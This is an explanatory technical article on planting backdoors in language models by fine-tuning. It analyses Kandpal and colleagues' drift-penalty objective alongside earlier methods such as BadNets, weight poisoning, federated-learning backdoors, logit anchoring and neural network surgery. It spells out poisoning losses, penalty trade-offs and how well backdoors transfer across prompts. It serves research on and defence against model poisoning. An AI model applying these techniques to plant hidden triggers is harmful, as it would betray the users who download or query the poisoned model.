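# Backdooring language models by fine-tuning with a penalty on drift from the pretrained model

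## What a backdoor must do in a model that is used through prompts

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or, in an image, a small pattern. On other inputs the model behaves as its users expect, so they rarely notice the backdoor. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by training the model on poisoned data, which mixes clean, correctly labelled examples with examples that contain the trigger and carry the label the attacker wants. That label is called the target class. The target task is the job the backdoor interferes with, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

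In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in language models by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. They added a penalty that grows as the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) move away from their pretrained values, and they reported that the backdoor then carried over better to prompts that were not used in training. An attacker would want such a penalty because a backdoor must do much more in a language model than in the classifiers where researchers first studied the problem.

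### A classifier with one task

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays an outside trainer to train an image classifier. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she holds back some labelled images and accepts the network only if its accuracy on them reaches a threshold. The paper's backdoored traffic-sign network classified a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign, while its accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than 1%. The user's check cannot detect the backdoor because none of her test images has the sticker.

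This attacker's task is easy in one respect, because every future input will be an image of a known size and every output will be one of a fixed list of classes. Once deployed, the network will therefore apply the association it learned between sticker and class to the same kind of input, and choose from the same outputs, as in training.

Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is accuracy on target-task inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Inputs already in the target class are excluded because, on a test set split evenly between two classes, counting them would give a perfect classifier with no backdoor an ASR of 50%. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) used the same measure for text under the name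 "label flip rate", and its clean sentiment classifier still scored 4.2% because of ordinary errors. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without a clean model's score for comparison.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes backdoor poisoning, which works through the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker modifies the trained model directly. An attacker who downloads a language model, fine-tunes it on poisoned data and republishes it does both.

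### What a prompt leaves open

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model uses the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one.

A prompt alone is enough for many tasks. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 an instruction, some solved examples, or both, and let it continue the text. In this approach, which they called in-context learning, the input describes the task and the weights do not change. It is "zero-shot" with no solved examples, "one-shot" with one, and "few-shot" with several (typically 10 to 100 in their tests).

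Suppose a user wants to classify reviews this way. She chooses the solved examples, if any, along with a prompt format p and a label function l. The prompt format is the template that turns a text into a prompt, and the label function maps each class to the word the model must produce for it. A similar pair was already in use for models that fill a blank in a sentence. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) called the two parts a pattern and a verbalizer.

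The two prompts below contain the same review, "Fantastic movie!", and each has one solved example before it. Their formats and label words come from the sentiment prompts of Kandpal and colleagues.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format p | Review: (text) Sentiment: (label word) | (text) My overall feeling was that the movie was (label word) |
| Label function l | negative → "Negative"; positive → "Positive" | negative → "bad"; positive → "good" |
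| Text the model receives | Review: Terrible acting. Sentiment: Negative. Review: Fantastic movie! Sentiment: | Terrible acting. My overall feeling was that the movie was bad. Fantastic movie! My overall feeling was that the movie was |
| Scores that decide the class | "Negative" against "Positive" | "bad" against "good" |

In symbols, write h(v | s) for the logit the model gives to token v after text s. The score for class y is then

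f(y | x; p, l, c) = h( l(y) | the prompt that p and l build from c and x )

where x is the review and c stands for the solved examples. The predicted class F is the y with the highest score.

The two prompts ask the same question but call for different answer tokens. A backdoor that forces a negative answer has to raise the probability of "Negative" under the first prompt and "bad" under the second. Other formats in the same collection call for "No", or the digit 0 in a star rating. Associating the trigger with the word "Negative" would work for the first prompt but might have no effect under the others. The attacker therefore needs to tie the trigger to the class, whichever token the prompt uses for it.

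### Training on label words, and steadying the answers

Fine-tuning reduces a loss, a number that is large when the model's answers are wrong. For classification through prompts, the standard loss is cross-entropy over the label words. Schick and Schütze apply softmax to only the label words' scores. The loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the resulting probability of the correct class.

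Suppose a model gives "Positive" a score of 2 and "Negative" a score of 1 for a review. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the review's label is positive, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the attacker adds the trigger to the same review and labels it negative, the loss at the same scores is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training will raise the score for "Negative" and lower the score for "Positive" on that input. Plain cross-entropy on poisoned data averages these losses over the clean and triggered examples. It has no term for other tasks or for prompts outside the poisoned data.

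A backdoor's effect on few-shot answers is hard to measure because these answers are unstable even in models without a backdoor. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) kept the same solved examples in a GPT-3 sentiment prompt and changed only their order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. They traced much of the instability to a bias towards answers that were frequent in the prompt, answers that appeared near its end, and words that were common in the pretraining text.

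Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates this bias and corrects for it. They put a content-free text such as "N/A" where the review would go. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but in their example GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. For each real review, they then divide each label word's probability by its probability on the content-free text and pick the label with the larger result. If a review scores 60% positive and 40% negative, the results are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the prediction changes to negative. The procedure raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and Kandpal and colleagues used it throughout their backdoor experiments. Without it, a prompt that happened to favour the target class would show a high ASR for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

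Calibration is only a partial fix, and *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes how it can introduce a new bias when the task is to judge whether one sentence answers or implies another. With "N/A" in both slots, the two sentences match, so the model leans towards "entailment", and calibration then wrongly corrects for that lean.

Larger and newer models are still sensitive to small changes to a prompt. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, moved by 18 to 29 points in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, and a 70-billion-weight Llama model was no steadier than the smaller Llama model. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reviews the later literature and concludes that neither scale nor standard instruction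 tuning removes the sensitivity. In Sadrieh's experiments, 54% of the variation on individual examples came from the interaction between phrasing and example, so a phrasing that helps on one input can hurt on another.

These results measure ordinary accuracy, not how backdoors behave. But they show that we can't safely assume a behavior trained under one prompt, including a backdoor, will appear under another.

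### The attacker's three criteria

In the threat model of Kandpal and colleagues, the attacker takes an existing pretrained model, picks a target task, a trigger and a target class, fine-tunes the model, and releases it as downloadable weights or behind a paid interface. The users then choose p, l and the solved examples, and the attacker does not know what they will choose.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) still assumes this scenario, in which an attacker publishes a fine-tuned model in a public repository and needs the backdoor to keep working across contexts and user interactions. Earlier attacks on pretrained language models assumed a different user. In the work of Kurita and colleagues, the victim downloads the poisoned weights and fine-tunes them for a single task. The backdoor must survive that fine-tuning, but the resulting model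 is again a classifier that performs one task.

Here θ denotes the original weights, θ′ the attacker's weights, t(x) the text x with the trigger added, and y_t the target class. The attacker wants three conditions to hold for all reasonable choices of p, l and c.

- Attack success: on triggered inputs from the target task, the model practically always gives the target class.
  P[ F_θ′(t(x); p, l, c) = y_t ] ≈ 1
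- Clean accuracy: on target-task inputs without the trigger, the model is right at least as often as the original was.
  P[ F_θ′(x; p, l, c) = y ] ≥ P[ F_θ(x; p, l, c) = y ]
- Auxiliary-task performance: on tasks other than the target task, the model scores no worse than the original. S is whatever score suits the task.
  E[ S(F_θ′(x; p, l, c), y) ] ≥ E[ S(F_θ(x; p, l, c), y) ]

The authors count a prompt as "reasonable" if it reaches non-trivial accuracy on the target task, though they name no threshold. This sensibly excuses the attacker from prompts nobody would keep using. No experiment can check all reasonable prompts, so they tested held-out prompts, combinations of format and label function that they had not used in poisoning. They had twelve of these for sentiment but only one for each of the other three target tasks (news topics, question types and encyclopedia categories). Their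 auxiliary tasks were the classification tasks other than the one under attack, plus German-to-English translation, which they scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

### Why the criteria conflict

Each of these criteria is easy to meet on its own. A model that answers "negative" to everything has a perfect ASR but is useless as a classifier. The original model meets the clean-accuracy and auxiliary-task criteria exactly but has no backdoor.

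Attack success and clean accuracy compete because the same weights must give different answers to the same review with and without the trigger. Kurita and colleagues describe this conflict using gradients, the directions in which a small change of weights increases a loss fastest. If the gradients of the poisoning loss and the clean-task loss have a negative inner product, a small gradient step that lowers one loss raises the other. In their setting the two losses apply one after the other, but the same is true of any pair of losses that share weights. In one experiment, simple poisoning on reviews from a different source left an attack success rate of only 14.5% after the victim's fine-tuning, and clean accuracy of 83.1%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. With two other sources of reviews, however, the same method reached 100% attack success and kept clean accuracy above 90%.

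Clean accuracy is probably the attacker's smallest concern in a model used through prompts. The poisoned data include correctly labelled examples of the target task, so fine-tuning teaches the model the task along with the backdoor. Kandpal and colleagues found that clean accuracy rose in most of their models.

A sentiment backdoor mainly harms auxiliary tasks such as translation, which use the same weights as sentiment classification but get no protection from cross-entropy on film reviews. Schick and Schütze saw this kind of forgetting in harmless fine-tuning and countered it by adding some ordinary language-modelling loss. In the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, the sentiment backdoor reached an ASR of 100% on held-out prompts and lowered clean accuracy by one point. But even with the penalty on drift, news-topic accuracy fell from 82% to 60%, and the translation score fell from 28.5 to 11.8.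 A working backdoor doesn't always cause such large losses, since the 2.7-billion-weight model reached an ASR of 99% while its translation score fell only from about 24 to 22. Kandpal and colleagues describe most of their models as keeping at least 75% of their original performance on auxiliary tasks, which still allows a loss of up to a quarter.

Of the three criteria, only attack success requires the weights to move. The further they move, the more of the original model's abilities are at risk, so an attacker has good reason to look for a backdoor close to the pretrained weights. A penalty on drift from the pretrained model favors such backdoors directly. This is a good reason to expect the penalty to protect translation, but a much weaker reason to expect the backdoor to work on more prompts, since the penalty could just as easily have left the backdoor too weak to work outside its training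 format.

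## How the training objectives limit drift

The loss that Kandpal and colleagues minimise has two terms:

L(θ′) = −E[ log q(y | x; p, l) ] + λ ‖θ′ − θ‖₂

The first term is the cross-entropy on the poisoned data. E is the average over the poisoned examples, y is an example's label, and q is the probability that the attacker's weights θ′ assign to the label word for y. The paper writes f instead of q, but it also defines f as a logit. Logits can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so the formula only makes sense with q, the probability that softmax computes from f.

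The second term is the drift penalty. In it, ‖θ′ − θ‖₂ is the Euclidean distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. If one weight changes by 3, another by 4 and the rest not at all, the distance is 5. The attacker chooses λ, which sets how much loss each unit of distance adds.

With λ = 0, the loss is plain cross-entropy, and only the length and speed of training limit how far the weights move. If λ is very large, any move away from the pretrained weights adds more to the penalty than it takes off the cross-entropy, so training returns the pretrained model without a backdoor. Useful values lie between these extremes, but Kandpal and colleagues don't report the value they used.

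Unlike the first term, the penalty gives some protection to other tasks such as translation. But the loss doesn't directly reward a backdoor that works under other prompts, because all the poisoned examples for a task share one prompt format p and one label function l, and neither term includes a second prompt. The loss as written also has no solved examples, although the tests put four before each input. If the penalty helps the backdoor work under other prompts, it must do so indirectly, by changing which weights training reaches among the many that fit the poisoned data.

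### Training on the label word or on the whole text

Kandpal and colleagues compared this loss with plain cross-entropy and also with the language modelling loss, the usual loss for pretraining, which scores every token of a text:

L_LM(θ′) = −E[ Σₜ log q(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens of the formatted example, including its label word. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, "Review: Fantastic movie! Sentiment: Positive" has eight tokens, and the model predicts seven of them from the text before. Only the last prediction concerns the class. The other six train the model to continue a review and to write "Sentiment:" after it, and the longer the review, the smaller the label's share of the loss. In a triggered example the model must also predict the trigger, so this loss makes it more likely to write the trigger, which doesn't help an attacker who wants the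 model to react to it.

Cross-entropy over the label words leaves all of that out. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues made a similar choice in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), for a model that suggests the next word while someone types. Ordinary training scored every word in a 64-word sequence, while their attacker scored only the last word, which the backdoor was meant to control. They argue that this keeps the new model similar to the old one. Narrowing the loss may therefore limit drift even without a penalty, though it doesn't bound how far the weights can move.

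### What the missing square changes

Kandpal and colleagues print their objective twice, both times with the distance from the pretrained weights unsquared. The more common L2 penalty is (λ/2)‖δ‖², where δ = θ′ − θ is the change in the weights. Its pull back towards the pretrained weights has size λ‖δ‖, so it is zero at the start and grows with distance. The unsquared penalty λ‖δ‖ has the gradient λδ/‖δ‖. Since δ/‖δ‖ has length one, the pull has size λ at every distance.

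A constant pull creates a threshold. Let g be the gradient of the cross-entropy at the pretrained weights. A small move δ changes the total loss by about

g·δ + λ‖δ‖

The best direction is directly opposite g, where g·δ equals −‖g‖‖δ‖ and the total loss changes by (λ − ‖g‖)‖δ‖. If ‖g‖ is smaller than λ, this change is positive, so every small move raises the total loss and the weights do not move. The squared penalty has no such threshold, because the square of a small enough distance is negligible next to the distance itself. The weights therefore always move a little unless g is zero.

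If the cross-entropy gradient starts below the threshold λ, the weights would in practice hover around their starting values, because training takes steps of finite size and estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. A better solution might exist far away, but gradient descent would have trouble reaching it if the total loss rises in between. If the gradient starts above the threshold, the weights move until it has shrunk to size λ and balances the pull of the penalty.

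The missing square probably matters less than this contrast suggests. Suppose training with the unsquared penalty settles at distance r. The pull there is λδ/r, the same as that of a squared penalty with strength λ/r. Both penalties therefore balance the cross-entropy at the same points, and an attacker who tries several values of λ can reach much the same models with either. The penalties differ in how sharply the result depends on λ, especially near the threshold. The experiments may have used the squared version, since Kandpal and colleagues call their term an "ℓ2 regularizer", a name other authors use for the square.

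### Which moves a penalty removes

A penalty on distance does not shrink all changes equally. Take a loss with two independent directions, in each of which the ideal move is 1. The loss is ½k(δ − 1)² in each direction, where the curvature k measures how steeply the loss rises away from the ideal. Let k be 10 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, and add the squared penalty (λ/2)‖δ‖² with λ = 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives k(δ − 1) + λδ = 0, and so

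δ = k / (k + λ)

| | Steep direction (k = 10) | Shallow direction (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Move without a penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Move with the squared penalty, λ = 1 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33 |
| Move with the unsquared penalty, λ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.32 |

With the squared penalty, the steep move keeps almost its full length, while the shallow one shrinks by two thirds. The loss falls from 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 to about 0.15, which is 97% of the possible reduction. The distance moved is 0.97 instead of 1.41, or 68% of the unpenalised distance. The penalty therefore mostly shortens the moves that reduce the loss least for their length.

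This suggests how a penalty could help a backdoor carry over to other prompts. If the link between trigger and class lies in a steep direction, and whatever the model learns about its one training prompt lies in a shallow one, the penalty keeps the first and removes most of the second. But the example is only an illustration. It assumes that prompt-specific learning lies in the shallow direction, and the arithmetic alone can't confirm this. The opposite is also plausible, because every poisoned example has the same template, which might well produce the steep direction. The penalty would then preserve the part that ties the backdoor to its prompt.

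### Drift penalties from 2018 to 2021

Researchers had planted backdoors while limiting drift before Kandpal and colleagues did. These earlier methods differ mainly in what they keep close to the original model. Below, δᵢ is the change in weight i, and sᵢ is the logit for class i.

| Method | What it holds near the original | Term or limit |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | all weights, equally | λ Σᵢ δᵢ² |
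| Elastic weight consolidation | weights, according to their importance | λ Σᵢ Fᵢ δᵢ² |
| Neural network surgery | most weights, exactly | λ times the number of nonzero δᵢ, or in practice λ times the sum of their absolute values |
| Box constraint | every weight, to within ε | −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every i |
| Logit anchoring | logits on clean inputs | λ Σᵢ (sᵢ(θ′, x) − sᵢ(θ, x))² |

In 2018 the purpose was concealment. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server averages the changes they send back. An attacker who controls one device has to enlarge its change so that it survives the averaging, and a server that inspects the changes might then notice it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore trained the attacker's model with

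α L_class + (1 − α) L_ano

L_class is the prediction loss on clean and backdoor examples, and L_ano measures how unusual the model would look to the server. One such measure is the distance between the weights. If this distance is Euclidean, dividing the formula by α gives the objective of Kandpal and colleagues with λ = (1 − α)/α, and the same weights minimise both. For example, α = 0.8 corresponds to λ = 0.25.

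The penalty in Kurita and colleagues (2020) resembles these on paper but has a different aim. Their victim fine-tunes the poisoned model, and the attacker wants the backdoor to survive:

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ)ᵀ ∇L_FT(θ))

L_P is the loss on triggered examples and L_FT is the loss the victim will minimise. The penalty applies only when their gradients have a negative inner product, which means a small step of the victim's training would weaken the backdoor. For example, an inner product of −2 adds 2λ to the attacker's loss. The pretrained weights do not appear in the formula, so the attacker's model can end up far from them without being penalised. The inner product also predicts only the effect of the victim's first small step, while real fine-tuning takes many.

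Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, replaced the penalty with a hard limit that keeps each weight within ε of its original value. After every training step, their method moves any weight outside this interval back to the nearest edge. If a weight starts at 0.50 and ε is 0.10, a step to 0.63 ends at 0.60. The method does not pull weights inside the interval toward their original values. Garg and colleagues chose to limit each weight because rounding also changes each weight slightly, for example when someone stores a model with fewer bits, and such changes could hide an attack. However, this limits the total distance only loosely. If all N weights are at an edge, the model is ε√N from where it started, which is about 77,000 times ε for 6 billion weights.

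Later work often credits Garg and colleagues with an L2 penalty, but their paper has none. It comes from Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, who recast the box as

L/(1 + λ) + λ‖δ‖²/(1 + λ)

and compared their own method with it. Multiplying by 1 + λ turns this into L + λ‖δ‖², the ordinary squared penalty.

The L2 penalty treats all weights alike, although some affect the model's answers far more than others. Elastic weight consolidation, a method for teaching a network new tasks without erasing old ones, multiplies each squared change by an importance Fᵢ, which is large if a small change in weight i strongly alters the model's probabilities on a chosen set of data. The penalty for moving a weight with F = 4 is sixteen times the penalty for moving a weight with F = 0.25 by the same amount. Near a minimum of the clean loss, half the sum Σ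 Fᵢδᵢ² approximates the rise in that loss, though it ignores interactions between weights. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tried the method to make the backdoor last, and found no improvement.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues may not have tested the idea fairly. They divide each Fᵢ by the sum of all the Fᵢ, multiply by 0.9 and add 0.1. In a network with millions of weights, the first term averages less than one millionth, so the constant 0.1 is far larger for nearly every weight. If they ran the formula as printed, they mostly tested an L2 penalty at a tenth of the strength.

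Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Surgery*, wanted to limit side effects on individual inputs, which overall accuracy can hide. If five reviews in a hundred change from right to wrong and five others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although the model has changed ten answers. Their remedy was to alter as few weights as possible. Ideally the loss would count the changed weights, but a count has no useful gradient, so one of their methods penalises the sum of absolute changes instead:

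L(θ′) + λ Σᵢ |θ′ᵢ − θᵢ|

After each training step, this method shrinks every change by a fixed amount and sets any smaller change to zero. If the amount is 0.01, a change of 0.05 becomes 0.04 and a change of 0.004 becomes zero. This threshold applies to each weight separately, whereas with the unsquared Euclidean distance it applies to the gradient as a whole, and nearly all weights move once the gradient exceeds it. Other versions of surgery choose a fixed number of weights to change, either before or during training, and leave the rest at their original values.

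Their theoretical argument concerns a perceptron, a single artificial neuron, with d weights of which training may change m. They bound its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that such a family of models can label in every possible way:

m ≤ VC ≤ 2(m + 1) log₂( e·d / (m + 1) )

If only 10 of a perceptron's 1,000 weights can change (m = 10, d = 1,000), its VC dimension lies between 10 and about 175, compared with about 1,000 if all the weights can change. Changing fewer weights therefore allows fewer new behaviours. But the bound cannot be used to predict how many answers will change in a given case, because even one weight can alter most of them if it changes enough.

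### Holding the outputs fixed

Drift in behaviour can also be penalised directly. The loss in Garg and colleagues already had a term for this alongside the box:

L(x) = CE(M′(x), y_t) if x contains the trigger, and λ · CE(M′(x), M(x)) if it does not

CE is cross-entropy, M is the original model and M′ is the backdoored one. On clean inputs, the training target is M's prediction rather than the true label, so the term penalises M′ even for correcting M's mistakes. Here λ weights agreement with M's outputs, and only the box constraint limits how far the weights move.

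Logit anchoring, the method of Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, compares raw scores instead of predictions. For each clean input it adds up the squared changes in the logits, and the full loss is

L_total = L(D ∪ D\*)/(1 + λ) + λ L_anchor(D)/(1 + λ)

where D is the clean data and D\* the triggered data. Take a review to which the original model gives "Positive" a score of 2 and "Negative" a score of 1, or probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the backdoored model gives 2.5 and 0.5, the anchoring loss is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. If it gives 2.5 and 1.5, the anchoring loss is again 0.5, but the probabilities are still 73% and 27%. Anchoring is thus stricter than it needs to be if only the choice between label words matters.

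Zhang, Lyu and colleagues give two reasons to expect anchoring to preserve clean behaviour. One concerns overall accuracy. In a linear model at a minimum of its clean loss, they show that small logit changes uᵢ raise that loss by about the average of

Σᵢⱼ qᵢ qⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ)² / 4

where qᵢ is the original probability of class i. This is a reweighted form of the anchoring loss that counts only differences between logit changes. In the example, it gives about 0.10 for the scores 2.5 and 0.5, and zero for 2.5 and 1.5.

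The other result is a bound for single inputs. For small changes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, is at most about half the anchoring loss. For the scores 2.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.08 and the bound is 0.25. The bound is looser than necessary, because the properties of softmax limit the divergence to a quarter of the anchoring loss for changes of any size. A small anchoring loss on an input therefore guarantees that the probabilities on that input barely change.

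### Why a backdoored model should exist near the clean one

A drift penalty can work only if there are backdoored weights near the original ones. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues argue that there are. They start from a model at a local minimum of the clean loss, where the gradient is zero. Let H be the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the clean loss at that minimum, g\* the gradient of the loss on triggered examples, and ρ the ratio of triggered to clean examples.

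After a small move δ, the gradient of the clean loss is about Hδ. The combined loss has its minimum where this balances the gradient from the triggered examples, Hδ + ρg\* = 0, which gives

δ ≈ −ρ H⁻¹g\*

This move lowers the triggered loss by about ρ g\*ᵀH⁻¹g\*. Suppose that the backdoor works once the triggered loss has fallen by some amount Δ. Solving for the ρ that achieves this, and putting it back into the formula for δ, gives the distance that suffices:

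‖δ‖ ≈ Δ / ( ‖g\*‖ cos(g\*, H⁻¹g\*) )

The cosine is 1 when g\* and H⁻¹g\* point in the same direction and smaller otherwise. A backdoor is therefore close to the pretrained model if the trigger produces a steep gradient and the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

The side effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its distance, as the curvatures from the earlier example show. Let the gradient have size 2 and Δ be 1. If the gradient lies entirely along either of the two directions, the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0.5. But the clean loss rises by ½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25 in the steep direction and by only 0.0625 in the shallow one. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues therefore add the condition that g\* lie near the direction in which the clean loss is flattest. In logistic regression, this means that the trigger alters a feature that hardly varies in clean data, such as a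 usually blank corner of the image.

They also argue that ordinary training tends to find the nearby solution. Drawing on earlier theory, they assume that the time to reach a solution grows exponentially with its distance, and they expect training to stay in a deep, flat basin once it reaches one. Their measurements on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, fit this account. Ordinary training on poisoned data ended 2.1 units from the clean model when it started from that model, and 44 units away when it started from random weights. Fine-tuning therefore stays fairly close to its starting point even without a drift penalty, and adding one strengthens this tendency.

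The argument applies only loosely to prompted language models. It assumes that H is invertible, but large networks often have directions with almost no curvature. It treats the triggered loss as linear, but cross-entropy flattens as the model learns. More importantly, a pretrained language model is not at a minimum of the loss for classifying film reviews. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy in most of Kandpal and colleagues' models, so the loss on clean examples had a nonzero gradient, which the derivation sets to zero. The argument makes a nearby backdoor plausible, but it gives no reason to think the backdoor would work under other prompts.

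### Close in weights, close in behaviour

How much a model's outputs change depends on which weights move as well as how far. If a score is 100w₁ + 0.01w₂, moving w₁ by 0.1 changes it by 10, while moving w₂ by 10, a hundred times as far, changes it by only 0.1.

Real networks show the same mismatch. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues trained on the full data from the clean model and measured both kinds of drift:

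| Training | Distance in weights | Average squared logit change on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 2.109 | 0.998 |
| L2 penalty | 1.096 | 1.138 |
| Logit anchoring | 2.233 | 0.371 |

The L2 penalty roughly halved how far the weights moved, but the logits changed slightly more than without it. Anchoring changed the logits least, although the weights moved farthest. With only 640 training images, the L2 penalty did reduce the logit change, from 1.387 to 1.158, but anchoring reduced it to 0.356.

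The number of changed weights is no more reliable a guide to behaviour. When Zhang, Ren and colleagues let training change only 100,000 randomly chosen weights out of 110 million in a film-review classifier, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 65.7%, probably because those few weights had to change a lot.

An output penalty protects only the inputs on which training computes it, so these results don't show that an attacker should always use one. Suppose a score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is nonzero only for German text. If training computes the penalty only on English film reviews, w₂ can change by any amount without affecting the anchoring loss, and the damage appears only when someone asks for a translation. Anchoring on reviews in one prompt format likewise puts no direct limit on the model's answers in another. Shared weights may extend the protection to similar inputs, but the formula does not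 guarantee it. Elastic weight consolidation has a milder form of the same problem, since a weight that matters little for film reviews may matter a lot for translation.

An attacker can preserve more of the pretrained model's behaviour by computing the output penalty on more varied text. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) still uses this kind of penalty, keeping a tampered language model close to a reference model by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them on clean data. Defenders use related tools. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes regularisation and constraints on weight updates among the defences that apply during fine-tuning.

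A penalty on weight changes needs no sample of inputs, which suits an attacker who can't list the prompts that users will write. It restrains the model's answers to every prompt, but only loosely, because some small weight changes can still alter many answers. It also restrains the weight changes that the backdoor needs, so it could either reduce or increase drift on any particular held-out prompt.

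## The direct comparison on unseen prompts

Kandpal and colleagues ran one direct test of whether a drift penalty helps or hurts a backdoor under prompts the attacker never used. They describe it in a short appendix to their paper, which was a poster at a 2023 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The test was an ablation, meaning that they changed one part of the method, the loss, to see what it contributed.

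### Three losses on one task

The target task was sentiment classification on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Kandpal and colleagues planted the backdoor with plain cross-entropy, with the language modelling loss, and with cross-entropy plus the drift penalty. The poisoning prompt was "Review: (text) Sentiment:", with the label words "Negative" and "Positive".

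With every loss, the model learned to link the trigger to the target class under that prompt. Kandpal and colleagues report that without the penalty, the link did not always carry over to held-out prompts, and that the backdoor trained with the penalty carried over "much better" than the one trained with plain cross-entropy. It also carried over better than the one trained with the language modelling loss.

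An attacker who tested only the poisoning prompt would have seen three working backdoors and had no reason to prefer any of them. The model learns the backdoor with or without the penalty, and the reported benefit of the penalty is that the backdoor works on more prompts. At least at the strength used, the penalty did not leave the backdoor too weak to work outside its training format.

The size of the benefit is less clear. Kandpal and colleagues plot the ASRs but give no values in the text, and "much better" could describe a rise from 20% to 90% or from 60% to 95%. Since the unpenalised backdoors did "not always" carry over, they presumably carried over to some prompts, so carry-over doesn't require the penalty.

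The appendix also doesn't say which model they used. The paper lists four: GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), two GPT-Neo models (1.3 billion and 2.7 billion), and GPT-J (6 billion). This matters because the same backdoor behaved very differently in models of different sizes.

### What changes in a held-out prompt

The table shows the poisoning prompt, with seven of the twelve held-out sentiment prompts below it. Each prompt ends where the model must produce the label word.

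| Prompt format | Label words | What differs from the poisoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Review: (text) Sentiment: | Negative, Positive | nothing (this is the poisoning prompt) |
| Review: (text) Sentiment: | negative, positive | label words, by a capital letter |
| Input: (text). Answer: | Negative, Positive | format |
| Review: (text) Stars: | 0, 5 | both |
| Review: (text). Positive Review? | No, Yes | both |
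| My review for last night's film: (text). The critics agreed that this movie was | bad, good | both |
| (text). My friend asked me if I would recommend the movie, I said | no, yes | both |
| Did the author of the following tweet think the movie was good or bad? Tweet: (text) Answer: | bad, good | both |

The other five also change both the label words and the format, so ten of the twelve prompts change both, one changes only the label words, and one changes only the format.

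This makes it hard to tell which change to the prompt stops a backdoor from working. If a backdoor works under the poisoning prompt but not under the one about the critics, the cause might be the new sentence, the new words "bad" and "good", or the combination. Separating these would take two prompts that are not among the twelve: the original format with "bad" and "good", and the sentence about the critics with "Negative" and "Positive". The two prompts that do isolate a change differ only slightly from the original, although even changing "Negative" to "negative" requires the model to output a different token.

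The term "held-out" also overstates how unfamiliar the prompts are to the model, because each test input follows four solved examples with the same format and label words. The model has therefore seen how to answer before it reaches the triggered review. Kandpal and colleagues report no zero-shot tests, in which the model would have to infer from the format alone that 0 stars means a bad review.

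The solved examples can also weaken the backdoor. In a separate experiment, Kandpal and colleagues added the trigger to the solved examples but kept their correct labels, which gave the model evidence that the trigger doesn't predict the class. The ASR fell in every model they tested, and it fell further when more of the examples contained the trigger. The effect seemed stronger in smaller models, which they take as a sign that larger models rely more on their training and less on the prompt. Few users could protect themselves this way, because they would have to know the trigger. But the experiment shows that the choice of solved examples alone can make a backdoor fail the attacker's first criterion, a near-certain target class under every reasonable prompt.

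### Results on the twelve prompts

Kandpal and colleagues then tested sentiment backdoors trained with the drift penalty in the two GPT-Neo models and GPT-J on all twelve prompts. Each backdoor transferred across prompts to some extent, and ASR depended less on the prompt in larger models. In GPT-J, ASR exceeded 90% on every prompt.

The prompts call for different answer words, so this backdoor must do more than link the trigger to the word "Negative". In GPT-J, at least, the trigger must affect something that "Negative", "bad", "no" and the digit 0 have in common.

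The paper's main table gives an ASR of 100%, rounded to the nearest point, for the same model and task. It doesn't specify whether that figure is an average over the twelve prompts. If it is, the average is at least 99.5%, so the twelve prompts' shortfalls from 100% add up to at most 6 points, and no prompt has an ASR below 94%. The two statements agree either way, but readers probably can't use the main table to work out how the ASR varied in the smaller models.

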